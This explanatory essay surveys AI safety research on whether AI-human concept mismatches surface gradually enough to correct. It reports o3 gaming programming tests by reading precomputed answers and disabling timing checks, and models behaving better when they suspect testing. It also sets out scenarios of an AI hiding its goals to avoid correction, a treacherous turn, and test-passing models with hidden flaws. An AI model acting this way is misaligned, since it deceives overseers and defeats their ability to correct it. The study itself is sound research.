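# Whether mismatches between AI and human concepts surface gradually enough to correct

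## What a mismatch between AI and human concepts is, and how one could come to light

A concept is a way of grouping cases. The concept "bird" includes robins and ostriches but not butterflies. People use concepts to describe the world, predict what will happen and say what they want. AI systems that learn from data also form internal groupings, which may not match human concepts. A concept mismatch occurs when an AI system's concept and the human concept that people take it to match group some cases differently.

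Researchers in AI safety disagree about how such mismatches will come to light. Some expect them to appear early and gradually, so developers can fix them along the way. Others expect them to appear suddenly, or to stay hidden until the system is too capable to correct safely.

### Concepts, world models and ontologies

A world model is whatever a person or a machine uses to work out what is going on and what will happen next. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or an AI system represents the world. A person and an AI can have different ontologies without disagreeing about any case. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A person keeping track of the diamond might distinguish only "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI's world model might instead record what is at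 every point in space. A simple rule for converting the AI's description into the person's is to find the point where the diamond is, then check which of the person's three options covers it.

A mismatch can arise when an AI attaches a human word to something other than what people mean by it. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) cites an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. Its answers agree with ours as long as wolves appear in snow and other animals don't, but a picture of a wolf on grass would reveal the mismatch. People's concepts differ from one another's in similar ways. For example, young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a tall glass and a wide one will say that the tall glass holds more.

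Language models' concepts differ mildly from people's even for everyday words. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how good an example of its category each item is. They used a clustering algorithm to group the items by how more than 40 language models represent the words numerically. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the human categories and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.45, or about 0.55 at the best layer of each network. They did much worse on typicality, such as the judgment that an orange is a better example of a fruit than a squash is. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. The method needs access to a model's internals, which excluded closed commercial systems. It also does not show whether a model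 would answer wrongly if asked whether a squash is a fruit.

Mismatches matter for goals as well as descriptions. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) analysed machines that infer what people want from what they do. Such a machine can be systematically wrong about people's values if it ignores differences between their concepts and its own.

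A machine's own goals can also stop matching its world model when that model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the problem an agent faces when its goals refer to concepts that its new model no longer contains. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects. De Blanc proposed matching each state of the new model to the old states that behave most like it, and scoring it by the value the agent gave those old states. In a toy test, an agent wanted to stand at the right end of a corridor, and the matching preserved this goal when the agent learned that the corridor had five places instead of four. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large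 ontologies. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedic entry *Ontological Crisis* adds that developers might detect such a change and fix it safely, or might miss it until something goes wrong.

### Finer-grained, higher-level and messy concepts

Christiano and colleagues distinguish mismatches by how the AI's concepts relate to ours. The AI's concepts may be finer-grained. For example, people think in terms of solid objects and fluids, while the AI represents only atoms and empty space. The researchers find this textbook picture of a mismatch useful for building simple examples but do not think it very likely. The AI's concepts can in principle be translated into ours, as with the diamond, but the translation rule may become very long if it has to go from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and then to people in a room.

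The AI's concepts may also be higher-level than ours. The report describes a hypothetical system that makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without reference to what individuals believe or want. Its forecasts could be accurate and still leave out what people care about. Cappelen and Dever's *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* gives a related example from the philosophy of language. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather, traffic and other data to find out why average lifespans in a community are falling. It identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system, and no human word or description covers that factor. Cappelen and Dever think people could still partly understand such a system. People can work with the overlap where its concept contains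 ours and something more, or is a coarser version of ours.

People can learn some concepts that only machines have had. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. Their example of a machine-only concept is the pattern behind AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and nobody has yet explained the general idea behind it. They also cite earlier work in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and successfully taught them to four leading grandmasters.

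Christiano and colleagues worry most, by a wide margin, about a "messy" mismatch, in which people would not recognise the AI's internal categories as abstractions at all, let alone as finer or higher-level versions of their own. Their evidence in 2021 was that researchers could identify some structures inside large language models but could not make sense of many others. They left open the possibility that the unexplained parts held ordinary human concepts that nobody had located yet. If those parts really are messy, there may be no short rule for translating them. Without one, developers have no obvious way to match the AI's concept to a human one and count the disagreements.

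### Having a concept and acting on it

A system can behave badly even though it has the human concept. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documents cheating on programming tests by OpenAI's model o3. When one test called for a fast program, o3 wrote code that looked up the answer the scoring software had already computed and disabled a step the software needed to measure the running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. It could apply the concept of what the user intended, but the concept did not govern what it did. METR contrasts this with an older program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have recognised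 its own cheating.

Better examples might fix a concept that is slightly off, but they offer little for a model that already has the concept but doesn't act on it. METR found that adding an instruction not to cheat had almost no effect on o3 in one task, where it still planned to cheat in most runs. The two problems are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its cheating fit the user's intention, which may point to a real mismatch about what the user wanted.

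### Four conditions for correcting a mismatch in time

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong, change it and try again. The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that humanity probably survives advanced AI wherever this loop works, so the danger lies in the cases where it fails. For a concept mismatch to surface gradually enough to correct, four conditions must hold.

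People can correct a mismatch as it develops only if it grows in small steps. If it grows in one jump, developers have to get the first system after the jump right on the first attempt. People who expect small steps usually assume approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capability does not jump when computing power and research effort rise gradually.

A mismatch surfaces when it produces a sign that developers can notice. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one kind of sign with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but during a dive into the ocean, both shrink. This contradiction reveals that the traveller lacks the concept of depth. The researchers built a numerical score for such contradictions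 and ran 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth. The score was higher for the round Earth when it weighted concepts by their relevance to the task, while a plain geometric comparison did not distinguish the two worlds. Developers who use the wrong measure can therefore miss a sign that exists.

A correction can hide a problem without fixing it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers still have the same trouble. METR warns of a similar result if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the penalty also rewards cheating that the monitor misses.

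Finally, people need time to make the correction. The essay's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harm became clear only after decades of large-scale use, and no laboratory test could have shown it.

### A mismatch that triples without showing

These conditions can fail separately. In an invented example, an AI system applies a human concept to 10,000 cases, and people can check its answers in 9,000 of them but not in the other 1,000. Developers release one version and later a more capable one.

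| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in the 9,000 checkable cases | 100 | 100 |
| Disagreements in the 1,000 uncheckable cases | 100 | 500 |
| Visible error rate | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| True error rate | 2% | 6% |

The visible rate is 100 out of 9,000 for both versions. The true rate triples, from 200 to 600 out of 10,000, and version 2 is wrong in half of the uncheckable cases. Small steps alone would not reveal this increase. If the change were spread over 40 releases, each adding ten disagreements in the uncheckable cases, the visible rate would never move. Repairing every error that people can see would bring version 2's visible rate down to zero but leave its true rate at 5%, unless the repair also improved the answers nobody can check.

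*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a mathematical model of training. A variable is observable for a person who has direct access to it, and latent for that person otherwise. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Developers with the same reports can check its answers about rain but not those about sunshine, which the reports leave out, so their feedback on sunshine cannot depend directly on whether the answers are true. The mathematical model assumes that people and the AI share the same variables, with the same names. That assumption fails under a concept mismatch, because the word "sunshine" might then refer to something slightly different in the AI's world model.

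The boundary between checkable and uncheckable cases can move. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers had only inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846. In the invented example, suppose a new instrument lets people check a random 500 of the 1,000 hidden cases. They would expect to find about 50 more errors in version 1 and about 250 more in version 2. The visible error rates would rise to roughly 1.6% and 3.7%, making it clear that the mismatch had grown.

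### Typical-case and worst-case reasoning

How much weight to give such an example depends on whether one uses typical-case or worst-case reasoning. People who use typical-case reasoning plan for likely mismatches and rely on testing and repair to handle them. They would want to know how often a new version shifts its errors into cases that people cannot check. People who use worst-case reasoning accept a method only if nobody can describe a plausible mismatch that defeats it. For them, the example already counts against any method that relies on the visible error rate.

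Christiano and colleagues use worst-case reasoning. One side proposes a way to train an AI to report what it knows, and the other looks for a plausible situation in which the training would fail. A single such situation is enough to reject the proposal, "regardless of how likely that is". This is a standard for judging methods, not necessarily a forecast. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares it with cryptography. The inventors of public-key encryption assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They did not believe this usually happens, but a scheme that is safe under that assumption is also safe when an eavesdropper reads fewer messages.

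In some situations the worst case is also a reasonable prediction. According to the essay, if a capable AI is searching for a plan that its overseers will miss, it will probably find one even if such plans are rare. The training algorithm, by contrast, does not search for harmful models, so what matters is how common they are among the models it could produce. The likelihood of a mismatch therefore matters a good deal when the mismatch arises as a by-product of training. Christiano and colleagues favor the stricter standard partly because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with few clear warnings and too little time to develop another.

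## The case that mismatches appear early and in small steps

Some researchers doubt that safety methods will fail so abruptly, because they expect AI systems to improve in steps small enough that each new problem first appears in a mild form. *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), an article in the news outlet Transformer, quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thinks current methods will be enough. "We can fail at it many times and still be OK," he writes. He does not expect any single new model to bring a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital, they improve slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth.

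OpenAI adopted a similar view in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a single transformative moment. It therefore treated its early systems with more caution than their power seemed to warrant, and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects the first AGI to be one in a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. On this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing and studying the current one.

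The choice of view affects who has to prove what before a release. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported his argument that the new position favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

### Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) set out the assumption behind this view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. Their approach can tolerate some surprises, as long as these are rare enough to handle with reasonable resources and no model goes from incapable to reliably capable at a task in one jump. A jump should also stay within a narrow skill, so that weaknesses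 in other skills limit what the model can do with it.

If the assumption holds, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and discover flawed beliefs as capabilities improve. They can prepare for what the next several increases in scale might plausibly bring and leave more powerful AI for later. For example, they can strengthen the sealed environments in which models run before any model can copy itself out. Shah and colleagues also value gradual release because users may discover abilities that the company missed. They concede that if one step led from today's chatbots to AI that made all human work obsolete, developers would very likely have overlooked a major problem.

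Part of the evidence comes from the history of technology. Grace and colleagues searched for sudden progress on measures that people were trying to improve. They found several jumps worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but such jumps were rare. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because, when thousands of people work towards a goal, they divide it into many smaller problems. If the goal requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If one solution can stand in for another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and their ups and downs partly cancel out.

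The rest of the evidence comes from studies of AI models. Owen (2024) predicted scores on broad collections of tests for models trained with ten times more computing power, but was off by up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point from experiments that used a twentieth of the computing power. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that a single underlying factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as computing power grew 100,000-fold.

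Performance on single tasks is less predictable. Shah and colleagues found a few cases in which accuracy jumped from chance level to more than 90%. This happened with GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and with GPT-4 on a test chosen to trip up language models. In both cases, computing power had grown about tenfold or more. On most tasks with a reported jump, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points.

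Scoring rules can also make smooth progress look sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued. Suppose a model earns a point only if it gets ten symbols in a row right. If its accuracy on each symbol rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, its score rises from about 11% to 35% and then to 90%. A measure that gave credit for each symbol would show no jump. Shah and colleagues admit that this is only partly reassuring. People often care about the all-or-nothing result, and researchers may pick out the smooth measure only after seeing the jump.

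All of these measurements are of task performance. They do not compare a model's concepts with people's, so a smooth benchmark trend is at best indirect evidence about concept mismatch. Shah and colleagues treat superhuman concepts as a separate problem. They plan to handle it through amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge what other AI systems do. They expect this to work when the AI is moderately more capable than its overseers, even if it would not work for superintelligence.

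Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leaves ontological crises to future work, on the grounds that the reasoning that models did while answering a question in 2025 was much too weak to rebuild a world model and shift the model's goals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* (2025), suspected that the paper was already wrong to treat such shifts as far off.

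### Small steps can still come quickly

Approximate continuity relates capability to the resources that go into it, and does not limit how fast capability can rise from month to month. Shah and colleagues think AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up the research again. They illustrate this with a simplified growth model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software efficiency, *A*, improves at a rate proportional to *A*^γ. When γ is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

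Whether γ exceeds 1 depends on the returns to research, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Returns above 1 produce the runaway case. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the returns at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates in other areas of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Suppose, for example, that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 70% as long as the last. The tenth then takes about 15 days. None of these steps is a jump relative to the research that went into it, but developers have much less time to study each new system. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research by a similar factor.

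The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, raised a related objection in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. OpenAI expects AI to make the future more different from today than today is from the 1500s, with the transformation beginning within a few years. MIRI finds this prediction reasonable but replies that being able to predict an upheaval does not make it safer.

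### Why small steps would produce useful warnings

Smooth progress helps developers only if the systems along the way reveal something about the dangerous ones. Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) gives the main argument that they would. Kulveit contrasts a true step with a very steep slope, which looks like a step from a distance but has points partway up. If AI progress follows a slope, there will be systems with fairly general abilities that are still bad at dangerous plans, and systems that have begun to deceive people but do it badly.

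Such systems would give researchers more than one attempt. Researchers could try safety methods on real but clumsy deception and show doubters convincing examples. They could also make an AI of roughly human ability safe, then use it to help make its successor safe. In Kulveit's example, developers training a large model constantly test its ability to deceive. The model cannot go from very bad at deception to lethal in a single training step, so developers can slow down or stop when its scores begin to rise.

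The same argument can apply to a mismatch about a concept such as "the diamond is safe". In the thought experiment about a guarded vault, Christiano and colleagues describe a weak AI that sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in ways that are extremely obvious to people. Developers would learn from this tampering that the AI measured success by whether a diamond appeared on the screen, and they would learn it before the AI could fool anyone.

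One commenter on Kulveit's essay asked how continuity would help if an AI goes from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that developers would still choose whether to continue training, and that sensible monitoring could let them stop near human level. An earlier, smaller accident might have persuaded them to set up such monitoring. The commenter thought even a year or two would be too short to solve hard safety problems, and that competition would rule out a pause. Another commenter pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend that it had stopped improving near human level.

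Another concern in the replies was that an AI only slightly more capable than its predecessor may be the first that could kill everyone. Testers cannot safely give it a real chance to do so, so its good behaviour in tests might not carry over to use, where the context is different. Kulveit would rather aim for a world in which no single AI ever has the power to kill everyone.

The two sides also disagree about which quantities will change smoothly. Another commenter noted that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect some curves to look continuous in hindsight, but not the ones with the most practical impact. Kulveit agrees that the key question is whether the important quantities jump. He suspects that people's expectations about this come from long habits of mathematical thinking, which is why single pieces of evidence rarely change them.

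### Two reasons to think the problem may never become serious

People can be optimistic without believing that developers will repair a severe mismatch. Christiano and colleagues found that generally optimistic people seemed to hold one of two hopes. Nobody they had spoken to thought it would be fine to leave the problem unsolved and let AI systems take actions that people could not understand.

One hope is that getting an AI to report what it knows will be easy, however intelligent the AI becomes. Developers would train it on questions that people can answer with confidence, and it would then answer harder questions honestly. This is plausible because an AI that predicts events must already have worked out what is going on, and its most natural way to answer a question may be to put that understanding into human language. Christiano and colleagues do not consider this guaranteed, since a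 dishonest way of answering could fit the same training examples.

This hope has become more popular because of how developers now build language models. In 2019, leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand human values. Today's models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that the result "understands human values fairly innately". Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models depend on this understanding, because Claude has to know what people mean by "helpful" or "harmful" before it can follow them. Some researchers also expect different learners to converge on the same concepts as they improve, which would make mismatches shrink. But o3 cheated on programming tests, which showed that a model can know what people mean and still do something else.

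Under the other hope, superintelligent AI might still have knowledge it does not report, but developers would avoid the problem for a time by training weaker AIs on tasks that people can break into pieces and check. Those AIs would then help find a lasting solution. The researchers' main worry about this plan is that a model that predicts well may be cheaper to train than one that can explain its predictions. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, might cost far less to train than a model that could tell biologists why a protein folds as it does. If this is common, the most powerful models will contain knowledge that weaker assistants cannot explain.

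Christiano and colleagues would prefer a method that depends on neither hope, but they think theory can support both. Developers who know how a training method could fail know what to measure and how far they can trust the weaker assistants.

### Repairs so far

Jan Leike, who leads a team at Anthropic researching how to make AI systems act as people intend, gives evidence from recent models in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He was nervous early in 2025 because developers had begun to train models much more heavily by trial and error, and several of the resulting models cheated on tests or deceived people. By the end of the year he was more optimistic than he had ever been.

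His main evidence comes from automated auditing. One AI system sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and another judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. Models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested, so Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious. The final model was less suspicious and behaved better.

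Leike expects many small improvements to lead to AI systems that can do safety research at a human level. He writes that the transition "looks pretty continuous", so developers can update their safeguards along with the models. A reader replied that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model could all make the same mistake.

The audits show that developers can quickly reduce misbehaviour they know how to describe. The audits are weaker evidence about concept mismatch, because a judging AI with the same mistaken concept as the model will give wrong answers top scores. Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. With more capable models, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

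Others at the companies report similar good news but are more worried. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned, but titled his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that became better aligned on several measures as they grew more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

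*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that surfaced early enough for OpenAI to correct them, though its existing tests had missed them. A new model that could work alone for long periods failed in unexpected ways when a small group inside the company used it. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

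Seven weeks later, in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) was less confident about the years ahead. He called GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but he expects further jumps in capability at least as large as those of the past three years. These jumps would not necessarily break approximate continuity, since he attributes progress mainly to growing computing power. He worries that smarter machines work with higher-level concepts in increasingly unfamiliar situations, where they may not apply the values they learned in training the way a person would apply them.

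### From smooth capability to a visible mismatch

Approximate continuity does not imply that mismatches will surface gradually unless an AI's behaviour also changes in small steps as its capability grows. Mowshowitz expects behaviour to change abruptly when new strategies become workable, and notes that a risk can build up gradually and then materialise all at once.

Suppose an AI chooses between two plans by how well each fits its own concept of a good outcome. An ordinary plan always works and scores 10 by both the AI's concept and people's. A harder plan scores 12 by the AI's concept but 0 by people's, and a failed attempt scores 0 by both. The AI will prefer the harder plan once its chance of success exceeds 10/12, or about 83%. As that chance rises from 10% to 80%, the AI chooses the ordinary plan every time, and at 84% it switches. The mismatch stayed the same throughout, but the AI's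 choices didn't reveal it until it switched.

Defenders of the gradual view can reply that a real system faces thousands of choices with different thresholds. Some would change early, so developers would see a few strange decisions before they saw many. This is reasonable, and it resembles the argument that progress on many small problems adds up to smooth overall progress. But it helps only if people can check some of the early decisions. In the invented example of 10,000 cases, every new disagreement fell among the 1,000 that people could not check.

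The gradual view therefore also needs mismatches to be detectable. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) states and defends this premise. Under its plan, developers train a model and then audit it with many methods, including tools that examine its internal activity. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. They repeat this until no warning signs remain, and keep monitoring the model after release.

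The essay's evidence is that thorough testing might have caught almost all the misalignment that had arisen in ordinary training. This is encouraging about known failures, but it cannot settle the question, because a mismatch that escaped every test would not be among them.

Retraining until a model passes the tests also makes developers more likely to end up with one that passes for the wrong reason. Suppose that 80% of training runs produce a model with a visible problem, 15% produce a good model and 5% produce a model with a hidden problem. Developers discard every model with a visible problem and keep the first one that passes. The chance that it has a hidden problem is 5 in 20, or 25%, even though only 5% of runs produce such a model. This assumes that developers learn nothing from their failures. If each failure helps them train better, that chance falls.

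Anthropic acknowledges this danger in the essay and estimates that developers with a full set of excellent tests might safely go through thousands of rounds, while those with only two or three tests could run into trouble after a few. It limits the plan to AI of about human-expert ability because a system far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get around the tests in ways no human tester had imagined.

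Each correction must also remove the error. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a common training method in which a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores the main model's answers. Developers often retrain the reward model on new answers from the main model. The main model can learn to produce poor answers that the reward model overrates, and feedback on those answers then reinforces the reward model's mistakes. More rounds of training make the problem worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan prevented the collapse in simple simulations and in a small language model by penalising the main model for steering the reward model's later training.

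## The case that mismatches appear suddenly once an AI is more capable

Even if capability grows smoothly, good behaviour may not carry over from one system to the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, describes a context change problem, or "context disaster", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, but the same way of making decisions produces bad results once the AI is smarter or has more freedom to act.

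### Testing from one barrel and drawing from another

Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Context disaster*, an entry in the online technical encyclopedia Arbital. He is responding to the philosopher John Danaher, who described an objection to predictions of AI catastrophe that he considered forceful: developers can test an AI rigorously in a closed environment before they release it.

Yudkowsky compares testing a weak AI to drawing balls from barrel A, and a stronger AI's actions in the world to drawing balls from barrel B. If someone draws 300 balls at random from barrel A and all of them are white, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the balls in that barrel are black. They have no such guarantee about barrel B.

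What is true of a weaker AI may still be true of a smarter one. Nobody seriously doubts that electrons will have the same mass next year, although no logical proof rules out a change. Yudkowsky therefore accepts that he needs specific reasons to expect a difference. His three reasons are that a smarter AI chooses among more options, that it may hide its goals, and that its reasoning may lead to strange conclusions when it thinks harder. He thinks people who expect alignment to be difficult would rate their surprise at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10 if a weaker AI's alignment failed to carry over to a smarter one.

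He illustrates the first two reasons with a deliberately oversimplified story. Programmers train an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its tasks well. It then gains control of some simple robots and learns that tickling also works, so the programmers alter its goal to rule out tickling. Later it works out that heroin would produce far more of what it counts as happiness. By then it also understands that the programmers would alter its goal again, so it behaves reassuringly and waits. Eventually it turns every galaxy it can reach into tiny molecular machines that satisfy its definition of happiness using as few resources as possible.

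The tickling was the kind of early, mild warning that supporters of the gradual view hope for, and the programmers acted on it. But they blocked one route to the goal and left the underlying tendency in place.

### The same goal over a wider set of options

The argument also has a semi-formal version. Let *V* be how good an outcome is by people's true values, with 0 for the outcome of never running the AI. Let *U* be the score the AI gives the outcome. Early on, the AI can understand and carry out a narrow set of policies, Π₁, and it picks the one with the highest expected *U*, called π₁. Later it can choose from a wider set, Π₂, and picks π₂ in the same way. A context change problem of the simplest kind occurs when three things are true:

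- The programmers expect π₁ to be good for people: E[*V* | π₁] > 0 by their estimate.
- The early AI expects the same: E[*V* | π₁] > 0 by its estimate.
- The later AI expects π₂ to be bad for people: E[*V* | π₂] < 0 by its estimate.

Nobody deceives anyone in this case, and *U* stays the same. The later AI may understand that people would hate π₂, but it chooses π₂ anyway because *U* guides its choice. If the second estimate is negative while the first is positive, the early AI already expects its plan to end badly for people, even though they think it will end well. Yudkowsky calls this a "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

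The outcome can be good even if *U* does not match *V* exactly. John Wentworth, who researches how minds form concepts, gives a bound in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). If *U* is within ε of *V* for every option, then the AI's favourite option is at most 2ε worse for people than the best one available. In the worst case, *U* is ε too high for the chosen option and ε too low for the best one. An AI whose concept of a good outcome is slightly off everywhere therefore does little harm, however many options it gains.

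A concept causes trouble when it is close to ours in most cases but completely wrong in some. Wentworth illustrates this with a Soviet nail factory. When planners judge it by the number of nails, it makes huge numbers of useless tacks, and when they judge it by weight, it makes big useless lumps of metal. Number and weight were reasonable measures of output until the factory had a reason to look for the cases where they failed.

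### An AI that switches between two options

In the earlier example of two plans, the AI switched when the harder plan became likely enough to work. An AI can also switch because a bad option starts to score higher than a good one by the AI's concept of a good outcome. Suppose an AI chooses between option A, which scores 10 by that concept and is worth +10 to people, and option B, which is worth −100 to people. Option B scores *c*², where *c* is the AI's capability, because a more capable AI can produce more of what its concept counts as good. Developers test the AI at each whole-number value of *c*.

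| Capability *c* | AI's score for A | AI's score for B | AI's choice | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | A | +10 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | A | +10 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | A | +10 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | B | −100 |

The first three systems behave perfectly when tested and the fourth behaves disastrously, although the concept never changed and capability rose smoothly. The concept was already wrong about B at *c* = 1, where B's score was small and positive but its actual value was −100.

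The switch comes when *c*² passes 10, at about *c* = 3.16. The best score available to the AI, measured by its own concept, stays at 10 until then and climbs gently from there, but the value to people drops by 110 at once.

The example assumes that B does its full damage the first time the AI chooses it. But Kulveit describes in-between systems that attempt dangerous things badly. If such an AI could do only a little of B when it first switched, the harm might be small enough to survive and learn from. The gradual view is correct only if real failures typically happen this way, while the sudden view requires at least one important exception.

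### Asking about an option before the AI takes it

Besides watching what an AI chooses, testers can describe option B and ask the AI to rate it. At *c* = 1, 2 and 3 it would answer 1, 4 and 9. Anyone who saw the pattern would predict 16 at *c* = 4, and even a straight line through the last two answers gives 14. Both exceed 10, so the developers could foresee the switch before the AI chose B. This is a strong reply because the ratings rise gradually and can be measured, even though the behaviour changes suddenly. It works only if testers think of B and get a true rating.

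*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of someone who gets a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works, and the plans spread around the world. The design could also easily be turned into a bomb, and asking the model would have revealed this. Nobody asks, because the generator works as intended and testing it gives no sign that it could be a weapon.

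Testers may also be unable to recognise a true rating. The same essay imagines a medieval lord watching a more advanced enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. Testers who hear that the AI rates B at 2 face a similar difficulty if the real figure is 9.

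An AI that models its testers well may give the lower figure on purpose. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky compares such an AI to someone who will be able to steal ten billion dollars from you tomorrow. Asking this person for five-dollar bills today is a useless test, because an honest person and a con artist would both hand them over. If you started out thinking there was a 10% chance that the person was a con artist, a hundred of these gifts would leave your estimate at 10%.

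Danaher objected that on this view no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky agrees that short-term behaviour can't rule one out, but thinks other evidence could. For example, developers could keep a permanent record of an AI's thoughts from the start, which might capture its first intention to hide them.

### Possibilities that a weaker AI never considers

The AI also has to understand B to rate it. A weak system may have no rating for possibilities that will later dominate its choices. Yudkowsky gives some exotic examples, all involving AIs that follow explicit rules.

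One such AI cares about what its programmers meant, and it identifies the programmers as the most probable cause of the keystrokes on their console. While it considers only ordinary explanations, it identifies the people at the keyboard. A smarter version might realise that distant superintelligences have a reason to run many simulated copies of AIs like itself. It might then conclude that one of these superintelligences is the most probable cause of the keystrokes, and serve that superintelligence's wishes. Its rule for identifying its programmers would be unchanged, but would now give a different result.

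Another AI weights each possible universe by its simplicity multiplied by how much is at stake in it. At first it considers only universes much like the one people see. Later it considers more complicated, vastly larger ones. If a hypothesis is a thousand times less likely but has a million times as much at stake, it counts a thousand times as much in the AI's decisions. A rule that looked sensible in every test would then lead the AI to act on remote possibilities.

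Nobody builds language models around explicit rules like these, so the examples show what could go wrong more than what is likely to. But new information has shifted human concepts too. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on an AI safety podcast, discusses whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth says whales lie on the edge of both the fish and mammal groups. Once biologists could read genetic code, sorting animals by descent became more useful for most purposes. An AI could regroup borderline cases in the same way when it learns something new, and a test given before the discovery would not show how it would sort them afterwards.

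### Soares's sharp left turn

The option-switch example doesn't explain why an AI's goals would fail to improve along with its other abilities. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues that an AI's skills carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour does. He expects that some AI will eventually become good enough at subjects far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, to threaten the whole world. At about the same time, he expects the developers' success in making it behave well to prove shallow. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

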